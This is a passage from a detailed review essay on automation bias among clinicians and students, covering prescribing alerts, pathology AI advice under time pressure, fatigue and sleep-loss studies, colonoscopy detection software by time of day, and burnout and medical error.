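This would have removed about 12 of the 30 points. Applying the lower rate of opening to the error rates without alerts instead accounts for only 7 points. The remaining errors came from students doing worse even when they looked things up equally often. Those who never opened the page missed 57.5% of the errors without alerts and 82.8% with wrong alerts, so with wrong alerts they apparently also made less use of what they already knew. Of the five steps of a check, the alerts seem to have weakened both the independent view and the search for evidence.

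The calculation assumes that opening the page helps students catch the error, which Lyell and colleagues consider very likely. But the researchers did not assign students to look things up. Careful students may both read more and catch more errors, and students who already suspect a medicine have a reason to open its page. Some of the apparent benefit of reading is therefore probably due to that earlier suspicion.

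Students spent 33.6% of their time on drug pages in simple cases and 19.5% in hard ones. Based on the median times, that is about 55 seconds for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 seconds per medicine in simple cases and 8 in hard ones. Yet in hard cases they were not significantly less likely to open the page on the dangerous medicine, and they missed no more errors. Lyell and colleagues call this puzzling and suggest that even the simple cases may have been demanding enough to bring out automation bias in full. The students may also have cut their reading where it mattered least, which would fit the rival prediction about selective checking. The share of time is a crude measure, because typing in eight prescriptions takes longer than typing in three. Software faults and outliers also left the researchers without a usable figure in about a fifth of the cases where students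 opened a page.

### What low load could mean

Lyell and colleagues favour disengagement as the explanation. People tend to prefer quick, easy thinking to slow, accurate thinking, and a student who relies on the alerts feels little strain but misses whatever the system misses. The log data give this some support, since students who made omission errors spent 24.7% of their time on drug pages, compared with 28.4% for those who made none, but the gap is small. A weaker version of the same pattern also appeared when the alerts were off, so students can evidently disengage without them.

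The load scores may simply have measured effort. A rating of mental load can reflect how much a case demanded or how much the student put in. A student who opens eight drug pages and compares each with the patient's kidney function has worked harder than one who copies out the list, and will probably report a higher load. On this reading, low load results from not checking and does not itself cause errors. The hard cases raised the students' load, and if load itself made students more or less likely to miss errors, the number of missed errors should have changed. The experiment detected no such change, though it could have missed a small one.

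Commission errors fit this explanation less well. Students who complied with false alarms also read less, so they should have reported lower load too, but they didn't. Perhaps the alert made everyone pause to think, whatever they then decided.

Noticing the error could also have raised the students' mental load. A student who notices a dangerous medicine has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it, and may therefore rate the case as more demanding. If so, the students who missed the error found the case easy because, as far as they knew, nothing had gone wrong. The commission errors are some evidence against this explanation too. Overriding a false alarm means contradicting the software and giving a reason, which ought to feel harder than removing a medicine, yet load did not differ. A better test would measure load continuously, for example through pupil size, and examine it before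 the student reaches the dangerous medicine.

Finally, the participants were students. Someone who doesn't know that a medicine harms failing kidneys has no problem to think through, so ignorance could cause both the low mental load and the missed error. An experienced pharmacist might spot the same problem with little effort. The link between low load and missed errors could therefore disappear or even reverse in working staff.

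Low effort seems the most plausible explanation, and disengagement is probably one reason some students made so little. The finding suggests that a clinician who feels in control of the work may not be checking, and that a low load score after a hospital installs a tool is not by itself a good sign. Whatever the explanation, it doesn't mean that clinicians with a light load are less safe or that hospitals should make the work harder.

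### How the review and the experiment can both be right

The 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera seems to support the opposite conclusion, since they linked automation bias to higher cognitive load and suggested reducing that load as a remedy.

Both findings can be true, because the review compared different tasks while the 2018 analysis compared people doing the same task. More people may rely on the tool when a task is hard to verify, while those who still do the verification report the highest load.

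If the review is right, the difficulty of the prescribing cases should still have mattered, since more medicines mean more to verify. Either the increase from three medicines to eight was too small, or the effect depends on how hard each medicine is to verify rather than how many there are. Looking up one medicine takes the same few clicks whether the list is long or short. No study seems to have separated the number of medicines from the difficulty of verifying each one.

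The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A link from each alert to the relevant paragraph of the drug reference makes verifying easier, and should help under either explanation. A tool that makes prescribing feel effortless also reduces load, but it may do so by removing the thinking that catches errors. Writers on clinical AI still tend to overlook this difference. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating such tools, states that high "extraneous" load, meaning effort caused by a badly presented task rather than by the problem itself, increases reliance on AI output. That may well be true, but the Macquarie experiment didn't test it, because its hard cases added clinical content rather than clutter.

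### Evidence from practising staff

Lyell and colleagues called for their experiment to be repeated with experienced clinicians. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the design, but none appears to have repeated it in full, with wrong alerts, mental load and checking all measured in working prescribers.

The closest evidence on how clinicians check automated advice comes from a trial with 30 US pharmacists, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Each pharmacist compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images 200 times, half of the time with AI advice, while a webcam tracked their eyes. The researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy to 79%. When the pharmacists had AI advice, 19% to 26% of their fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) were on the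 AI's panels, but they looked at the photograph of the pills as many times as they did without AI. When the advice was wrong, they spent longer looking at both the photograph and the reference image.

The students did nearly the opposite. Experience may partly explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. The pharmacists could see the evidence next to the advice, while the students had to open a page to find it. People also have a reason to look again when advice clashes with a photograph they can see, but not when an alert is missing. Eye movements don't measure how many errors the pharmacists caught, and the students often looked at the evidence and still made the wrong decision.

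Experience seems to reduce automation bias in studies of diagnosis. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested students and primary care doctors on ear infections. A score above 1 meant that the AI was misleading people towards the wrong diagnosis. Students scored 1.4, doctors with up to five years' experience 1.2, those with six to ten years 1.1, and those with eleven or more 0.9. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, more advanced trainees had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but with only 20 trainees the true figure could be quite different.

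Wrong suggestions also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The figures for the students may therefore be too high for senior doctors, but there is little reason to think the effect would vanish.

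Records from ordinary clinics also suggest that working staff let many errors through. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations from the software in 115. Of those recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final documentation. That is close to the 64% of false alarms that the students obeyed, although the tool, the errors and the setting were all different. The tool also helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their own first notes in 118 encounters. The records don't show whether the clinicians who kept a harmful recommendation were overloaded when they read it or barely thinking about it.

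## Time pressure and reliance on a tool's advice

The students in the prescribing experiment could take longer over a hard case, and they did. A pathologist who has to report thirty slides before an afternoon meeting can't. The standard hypothesis is that people rely more on a tool under time pressure, but experiments that imposed time pressure have given conflicting results.

### The pathology experiment

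Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked practising pathologists to estimate what percentage of the cells in a piece of tissue are tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA, because the test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree.

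The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage for 20 images on a web page. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, but the screen also showed an AI's estimate, the cells it had detected and example images meant to explain its answer. In each round, ten of the 20 images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI system and did not correct its mistakes. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

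The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They used 25% because direct DNA sequencing requires that share. They counted automation bias when a pathologist's first estimate, made alone, was correct, but the AI's estimate was wrong and the pathologist's second estimate, made with the AI, was also wrong. For example, if the true figure was 20%, the pathologist might estimate 15% alone, then 30% after the AI estimated 35%.

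Pathologists dropped a correct first judgment after wrong advice in 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, they dropped a wrong first judgment after correct advice. When pathologists crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they were therefore misled more often than helped, even though the AI brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. The average includes every point of improvement, while the threshold counts only changes that cross 25%.

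Earlier studies found similar rates. In a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, wrong advice led people to change a correct judgment in 6% to 11% of cases across several medical fields. Those figures are only roughly comparable with the 7%, because most of the earlier studies concerned yes-or-no decisions without images, and the rate depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. The 7% is also a share of all judgments made with AI, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. Among cases where the pathologist was right and the AI was wrong, the share who switched to the wrong answer must have been higher, so the other 93% is not the share of AI errors that pathologists caught.

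### What the countdown changed

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgments (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

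The countdown made the pathologists less accurate when they worked alone, though this effect was barely statistically significant. It did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. But it significantly increased the pathologists' reliance on the tool's advice, and the overturned judgments ended up further from the truth.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but no more frequent. Both findings rest on very few cases, because pathologists overturned a correct first judgment only 19 times in each condition. The average error of these reversals differed by 8.4 points between conditions. The researchers did not test this difference, and its standard error is about 6, so chance could easily have produced it. The equal counts are weak evidence that frequency stayed the same, since with 280 judgments in each condition they are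 compatible with a true rise of up to about four percentage points. The pathologists' first judgments were also less accurate under time pressure, so they probably had fewer correct ones to overturn.

That leaves the rise in reliance as the firmest result, and how much it means depends on how the researchers measured it.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study how people take advice usually measure it with the weight of advice:

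weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 70%, and the pathologist settles on 55%, the weight is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.5, meaning the pathologist moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is negative if the person moves away from the advice, above 1 if they overshoot it, and undefined if the advice equals their first estimate.

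Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, while GPs who received an algorithm's estimates of cancer risk moved 54% of the way. The pathologists averaged 0.51, but on a slightly different scale. To keep values between 0 and 1, the researchers divided the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. In the example, this gives 15 ÷ (15 + 15), which is again 0.5.

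The adjusted scale ignores whether the pathologist moved towards the advice or away from it. If the pathologist distrusts the AI's estimate of 70% and lowers their own from 40% to 25%, the original formula gives −0.5. The adjusted one gives 15 ÷ (15 + 45) = 0.25, as if the pathologist had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice.

Ordinary inconsistency also counts as reliance. The pathologists had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, and few people would give the same figure twice. A pathologist who ignores the AI's 70% but happens to say 40% the first time and 46% the second scores 6 ÷ (6 + 24) = 0.2. If hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, the score will rise under a countdown even if nobody relies more on the AI. The experiment had no group that did both rounds without AI, which would have shown how large this effect is.

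Some of the 38 reversals could have the same cause, since a pathologist whose first estimate was 24% might cross the threshold unaided the next time. A similar problem arises in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which some doctors diagnosed simulated patients with an AI assistant and others without one. A doctor who saw a wrong suggestion and gave the same diagnosis may have adopted it, but doctors working without the assistant sometimes made the same mistake. Researchers have to compare the two groups to learn how much the suggestions added to these errors, and the difference was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

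Rosbach and colleagues also used a second method, which predicts each final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. Without a countdown, the pathologist's own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. This method does account for direction, so it supports the finding that reliance rose, although the researchers didn't test the change in weights. Its weakness is that the pathologist and the AI were looking at the same tissue, so a careful second look would bring the pathologist closer to an accurate AI's estimate even if that estimate were hidden.

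Neither method shows whether the pathologist was right to change their estimate. In the example, going from 40% to 55% is perfect if the true figure is 55%, harmful if it is 40% and too small a change if it is 70%. The researchers therefore separated good advice, which was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, from bad advice, which was further away. Good advice had a weight of 0.74 and bad advice had a weight of 0.30. The pathologists could apparently tell the two apart to some extent, but bad advice still shifted their estimates towards it.

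### When leaning on the tool is reasonable

A person in a hurry makes worse judgments alone, which is a good reason to give more weight to a tool that doesn't get worse. Statistics offers a benchmark for this. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate mixture gives the advice this weight:

best weight = (own error)² ÷ ((own error)² + (tool's error)²)

Suppose the tool is exactly as accurate as an unhurried pathologist, with a typical error of 13.55 points. The best weight to give its advice is then 0.5. Under the countdown, the pathologists' own error grew to 15.29 points, which raises the best weight to 15.29² ÷ (15.29² + 13.55²), or 0.56. This rise of 0.06 equals the rise in reliance in the experiment. The close match is partly luck, since the tool's accuracy here is an assumption and errors on the same image are rarely independent. Still, a sensible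 response to being rushed could have increased reliance by at least as much as the experiment found.

A pathologist who responds to time pressure by giving the AI more weight on every image will be closer to the truth on most of them but further from it when the AI is wrong, unless they can spot its errors. The larger errors among the overturned judgments would fit this, if they are real.

Doctors can become much less accurate when they are short of time. *The PERFORM Study* gave questions on obstetrics and gynaecology to doctors in specialist training and to language models. A time limit cut the doctors' accuracy from 73.2% to 49.6% and the models' from 76.9% to 67.5%. The doctors did not see the models' answers, so the study did not test how they would have used them. But the models' lead grew from about 4 percentage points to about 18, so a hurried doctor would have had much more to gain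 from following their answers.

### Experience and confidence

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. The researchers sorted them into four experience bands, from under five years to over fifteen, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. The difference between the lowest and highest bands was 0.18, three times the effect of the countdown, although only two participants were in the lowest band.

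Pathologists who were more confident in an estimate they made alone later relied slightly less on the AI, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale, though this result was of borderline significance. Those who were more confident in their answer when working with the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. The second result is hard to interpret because they rated their confidence as they submitted the answer. They may have adopted the AI's figure because they were confident in it, or felt confident because they had adopted it.

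An experienced doctor who relies less on a tool may reject good advice as well as bad, so the results are not necessarily better. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, more than 200 dermatologists each classified 24 cases before and after seeing AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3% and wrong advice lowered it by 7%. The overall improvement in accuracy with AI did not differ significantly between established and early-career dermatologists.

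### Conflicting results from the laboratory

Experiments on other kinds of work give less consistent results. *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), a conference paper by the psychologist Stephen Rice and others, reported that people depended more on an automated aid when they had little time. In a follow-up, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission and varied both the time available and the reliability of the aid. People under time pressure again depended more on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

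Time pressure can improve performance by making people rely more on a reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes earlier work in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. When hurried, they followed it and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find and saw less benefit from time pressure when the targets were easy.

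*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) found no such benefit. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to check each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the advice came before people inspected the image, and everyone performed worse under time pressure. In the second, the advice came afterwards, and time pressure worsened the performance only of people working alone. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

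Later writers have interpreted Rieger and Manzey's study in opposite ways. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, while Salat, in a conference paper on how people work with AI, cites it as an example of time pressure leading to over-reliance. The study's main results concern performance, which is only an indirect measure of reliance. The most cautious interpretation is that time pressure did not produce the useful deference that Rice and colleagues had seen.

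*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), a third luggage experiment, measured checking more directly. It covered each image and recorded how much of it 45 novices uncovered, piece by piece, with a mouse. One group had five seconds per image and the other had ten. Participants had an aid for half of the images, and it was right 85% of the time. The shorter limit lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, but the hurried group showed no sign of depending more on the aid. In both groups, people with the aid searched less of the image before deciding that a bag was safe.

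The same experiment is relevant to the idea that busy people check selectively and well. Most of the weapons were in one quarter of the image. People with ten seconds found weapons equally often wherever they were, whereas people with five seconds did 4.8 percentage points worse when the weapon was somewhere unexpected. Looking first in the most likely place is a sensible way to use five seconds, but it makes unusual problems easier to miss.

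Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the decision of simulated face-recognition software, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them, correctly, that the software was right 92.3% of the time. Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of cases when the faces had been shown for two seconds, and in 14.8% when they had been shown for ten.

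The title calls this increased reliance, but Hua and colleagues point out that hurried people also made more mistakes at first, and so disagreed with the software more often. Their averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten. That works out at 48 changes for every 100 initial mistakes after two seconds and 46 after ten, so most of the extra changes probably came from having more mistakes to correct.

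Having less time to look at the faces did not significantly increase people's acceptance of the software's errors. On the cases the software got wrong, seeing its answer reduced people's accuracy by 44% after two seconds and 31% after ten. This points towards more acceptance under time pressure, but there were only two such cases at each time limit. How sure people were mattered more. When the software was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33% of the cases where they had been guessing and in about 7% of those where they had felt certain.

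### What might separate the results

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* lists three differences from earlier work by Rice and colleagues: the luggage study had much looser time limits, a less reliable aid, and a fairly easy task. All three affect how much a person gains by deferring to the aid. A luggage screener who is right 84% of the time under pressure gains almost nothing from an aid that is right 85% of the time, while someone who can barely see the target before it disappears gains a lot from an excellent aid. This suggests the results conflict less than they seem to, because in each case people did roughly what suited the task.

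The timing of the advice probably matters too. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid reduces the harm from time pressure only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. This fits the face-matching results, where the advice came second and narrowed the accuracy gap between having two seconds and having ten from about five points to about two. People who see the advice first may instead spend their few seconds looking for whatever it mentions. The pathologists had the AI's estimate in front of them during the second round, and a first estimate from two weeks earlier probably didn't help as an independent view. But forming a view first takes time, which hurried clinicians are short of.

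How long a check takes may matter most in hospitals, though none of these experiments varied it. In the image tasks, the evidence was on the screen, so people with five seconds could still check it, though less thoroughly. In the prescribing experiment, a ten-second limit on each medicine might have stopped students from opening the drug reference, leaving them to choose between the alert and their own memory. If so, time pressure should impair the checking of drug alerts and draft notes more than the checking of image readers. In a task closer to judging an alert or a draft note, Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice on managing uncrewed vehicles. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload.

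### A countdown and a crowded worklist

Web studies can easily impose a countdown, but few clinicians work to one. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel short of time because of the number of specimens waiting. A pathologist with a long list can spend five seconds on an obvious slide and five minutes on a doubtful one, or stay late. A countdown removes that freedom, so it may exaggerate the harm of being busy. It could also understate the harm, because ten images take a few minutes, while a crowded list lasts all day and often comes with poor sleep and interruptions. The participants also knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful than usual in both conditions.

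Studies of newer tools tend to give clinicians as much time as they want. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that interpreting a CT scan and writing the report took 26 minutes on average without AI and 13 minutes with a draft report from a language model that reads scans. They also said the AI had not found anything they had missed, which they attributed to their own careful review of each case. The researchers left open whether this would also be true on a normal day with many scans to report.

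Researchers could test the effect of a crowded list by giving pathologists one hour to review either 20 or 40 slides, with the same AI errors in both lists. Letting the pathologists divide the time as they liked would show which slides they hurry through and whether those are the ones the AI got wrong.

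## Whether tired or burnt-out clinicians check less well

Researchers can put people under time pressure in a few minutes, but making them tired takes a night, and burnout can't be assigned at all. Researchers have run controlled experiments on sleep loss, though not with clinicians. The evidence on late shifts comes from hospital records, and the evidence on burnout comes mostly from questionnaires.

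### Checking after twenty hours awake

A team at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether sleep loss makes people rely more on a decision aid. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When a part failed, an alarm went off and the aid named the fault. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. Half of them then had to send the right repair order themselves, while for the other half the aid carried out the repair steps once the student confirmed. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect.

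Each student did one session in the daytime and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the night session first. The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly across the two sessions before giving its first wrong diagnosis late in the second. Sixteen students encountered that error during the day and sixteen at night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (nearly asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
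| Time before sending the first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the relevant readings that students opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleepy students checked more, and nearly all of them caught the error. The extra three seconds could simply reflect tiredness, since tired people are slower at most things, but slowness doesn't explain why they opened more of the readings. Checking also seems to explain who caught the error. The nine daytime students who caught it had opened every relevant reading for that fault, while the seven who missed it had opened 61.5% on average.

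The extra checking made the work harder. At night the students rated their effort higher and were slower at a side task, clicking an icon to confirm a radio link. With the aid on, they still diagnosed over 98% of faults correctly, day or night, so the aid protected their routine performance when they were tired. But when the researchers switched it off for the last 40 minutes, students who had used the more automated version took much longer to identify faults at night than by day.

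The result on the wrong diagnosis is based on one decision per student. An exact test comparing 7 of 16 with 1 of 16 gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is only suggestive evidence. The evidence on checking is stronger because it compares each student with themselves on another day, but the differences are small.

The Berlin team suggests that the tired students checked more because they knew they were impaired and compensated, or because the clicking helped them stay awake. Either would require some spare capacity. The students faced only six or seven faults in each 40-minute block, a much lighter workload than a night shift with nine patients waiting. They had also lost only one night's sleep and knew when they could go home. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that sleepiness automatically makes people careless with a tool, but it is unknown whether people would still check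 more under a heavy workload or on a fourth night in a row.

### Trained staff and an imperfect aid

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 US military personnel on a job they had been trained to do, searching sonar scans of the sea floor for dangerous objects. They used software that marked possible targets but missed some and raised false alarms. They stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, at 7 am, 6 pm, about 12:30 am and 7 am the next day. They did one of the first two sessions without the software.

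| With the software | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong marks accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct marks rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that staff's over-use and under-use of the software both stayed the same as they tired, but their evidence supports only the conclusion about under-use. They report Bayes factors, which express how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than another. For under-use, meaning rejecting the software's correct marks, the data were nearly ten times as likely under "no change" as under "change". For over-use, meaning accepting its wrong marks, the factor was 1.01, which is no evidence either way.

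The tired sessions also always came last, so practice may have hidden some harm from fatigue. Participants took 103 minutes when rested and 73 minutes on the second morning. The study also doesn't show that the software kept their results steady, because nobody worked without it while tired, and the same research group had earlier found that trained staff kept up their performance without any aid.

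Participants did become worse at judging whether they were right. By the second morning, they were more confident in their false alarms than they had been when rested. This matters if busy clinicians check selectively. A pharmacist who verifies only the orders they feel unsure about depends on that feeling, and fatigue may weaken it before it affects accuracy.

The staff also said they trusted the software less, but they accepted and rejected its marks about as often as before.

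### Radiologists late in a shift

Records of real work suggest that clinicians become less accurate as a shift goes on. Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, analyzed 2.9 million examinations that a US teleradiology company read in 2015. A second radiologist or a quality review found 4,294 major discrepancies (0.15%). Errors were significantly more common late in a shift than early, and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours.

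Shifts with a major error were also busier, with an average of 119 examinations against 68 across all shifts. It is tempting to conclude that a heavy list makes each reading worse, but a radiologist who reads more scans simply has more chances to make a mistake. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average shift with an error in it would contain

mean + (standard deviation² ÷ mean) = 67.6 + (60.24² ÷ 67.6) ≈ 121 examinations

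That is almost exactly what Hanna and colleagues found, so these averages don't show that the risk per scan rises with volume. The late peak is harder to attribute to the number of scans read, because there can't be more radiologists in their eleventh hour of a shift than in their third. Unless they read many more scans per hour by then, the risk per scan must have gone up.

The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment by Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues that avoids the problem by giving everyone the same cases. Forty radiologists and residents (doctors in specialist training) looked for fractures in 60 sets of images before a day of clinical work and again after one. Their area under the curve fell from 0.885 to 0.852, meaning they ranked about three fewer pairs of cases correctly in every hundred. They also reported more fatigue and eye strain after work, but the researchers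 did not test whether the most tired readers lost the most accuracy.

Night work seems to matter too. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) found significantly higher rates of major discrepancies in studies that radiologists read overnight, and suggests keeping advanced scans for the daytime where possible. However, night-time scans may come from sicker patients.

None of this research concerns software. A radiologist who misses more fractures at the end of a shift will probably also miss more of the fractures that image-reading software left unmarked, since in both cases the radiologist has to spot the fracture unaided. The research doesn't show how readily the same radiologist would follow a wrong mark, and the results from the Berlin students are a reason not to guess.

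### Colonoscopy by time of day

The best clinical data on how clinicians work with a tool late in the day come from colonoscopy. The doctor or nurse passes a camera to the far end of the colon and looks for growths while drawing it back. Detection software watches the same video and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the operator finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

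Three studies have compared this rate earlier and later in the day, with and without the software. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed 1,780 examinations from two randomised trials in Wuhan. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 795 patients at four Danish centres, which switched the software on or off every two weeks.

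| | What counts as late | Without software, early to late | With detection software, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The last two hours of the morning or afternoon | 13.7% to 5.7% | 25.3% to 14.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Fourth to seventh procedure of the day | 39.4% to 40.9% | 49.9% to 39.9% |
| Lagström and colleagues | After noon | 46.7% to 46.3% | 57.7% to 61.9% |

According to the abstract of the Wuhan study, AI may reduce the decline. The detection rate in the study's AI groups combined held steady, at 23.0% early and 22.1% late, but those groups used two different tools. One was detection software. The other monitored how the doctor withdrew the camera, including its speed, and so addressed polyps that never come into view because the doctor is rushing. Detection was 19.5% early and 20.0% late with the monitor alone, and rose from 27.8% to 35.4% with both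 tools.

With detection software alone, the adenoma detection rate fell by 10.6 percentage points from early to late examinations, compared with 8.0 points without any tool. The fall with the software was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but significance was very unlikely with only 268 patients in that group. The odds of finding an adenoma were about twice as high in early examinations as in late ones, close to the 2.4 times seen without software. In Wuhan, the tool that supervised the doctors probably kept late examinations up to standard, rather than the detection software, which the doctors supervised.

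Rushing can't fully explain the decline, though. When unassisted doctors took at least six minutes to withdraw the camera, detection still fell from 17.5% to 7.1%. The trials didn't assign patients to a time of day, and the early sessions had more screening patients. The researchers adjusted for this and several other differences.

In Montreal, the pattern was the opposite. Detection did not decline later in the day without the software, but with it, detection fell enough to erase the software's entire benefit. Huang and colleagues suggest that the cause is alert fatigue, meaning that doctors respond less to the software's prompts after hours of them. They did not measure responses to prompts, so this is a guess. The contrast is also uncertain. Detection fell by 10 points with the software and rose by 1.5 without it, a gap of 11.5 points. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the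 standard error of that gap is about 6 points, so the gap is just short of statistical significance.

The Danish study found no decline for the software to offset. Its results may differ from Wuhan's partly because the two studies divided the day differently. The Danish study split the day at noon, so an examination at 11:30 counted as early, while the Wuhan team counted it as late because it came just before the lunch break. If people tire towards the end of each half-day and recover over lunch, the Danish split would hide that pattern.

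The three studies show that detection software usually helps, but not whether it helps more or less when the operator is tired. They also can't show whether tired operators follow the software more readily, because detection rates can fall later in the day for several reasons. Doctors may dismiss correct marks, stop looking outside the marked areas, or move the camera too fast for the software to detect anything. To tell these apart, someone would have to review the recordings and count how often each happened.

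A prompt can also raise performance throughout the day without stopping it from falling in later hours. *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time* found that a prompt in the health record of US primary care practices was associated with a rise of 9.5 percentage points in flu vaccination, but rates still fell as the clinic day went on. The fall could reflect tired staff or appointments running late.

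### Burnout and medical error

Sleep relieves fatigue but doesn't cure burnout, so we can learn little from the findings on sleep loss about a doctor who has been exhausted for a year. Researchers studying burnout have also mostly looked at whether burnt-out clinicians make more errors of their own, rather than whether they check automated tools less well.

The most frequently cited survey, published by Tawfik and colleagues in 2018, covered more than 6,500 US doctors. Sucharitrak reports that the burnt-out doctors were more than twice as likely as the others to have made a serious error recently, whatever safety grade they gave their own unit. A 2022 meta-analysis by Hodkinson and colleagues in the *BMJ* pooled 170 observational studies of doctors and found a similar figure, about twice the odds of a patient safety incident. A 2019 meta-analysis by Tawfik and colleagues found signs that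 the literature exaggerates the link.

Doctors in the 2018 survey reported their own errors. A reduced sense of accomplishment is part of burnout, so a burnt-out doctor may report as a serious error something a happier colleague would soon forget. Burnt-out doctors would then report more errors even if they practised as well as their colleagues. Self-report is an especially poor measure of supervision, because a doctor who signs a note without noticing that the penicillin line is wrong doesn't know there is an error to report.

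In a 2008 *BMJ* study, Fahrenkopf and colleagues followed 123 residents at three US children's hospitals and searched for medication errors instead of asking residents to report them. Residents who met the criteria for depression made 1.55 errors a month, about six times the 0.25 made by the others. Burnt-out residents made 0.45 errors a month, compared with 0.53 among the rest.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it doesn't support the usual claim, but it is weak. About three quarters of the residents were burnt out, which left a small comparison group, and the study found only 45 errors. The confidence intervals were wide enough that burnt-out residents could have had twice the error rate of the others. Still, depression and burnout overlap, so a survey that measures only burnout may attribute to it harm that depression causes.

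### Errors as a cause of burnout

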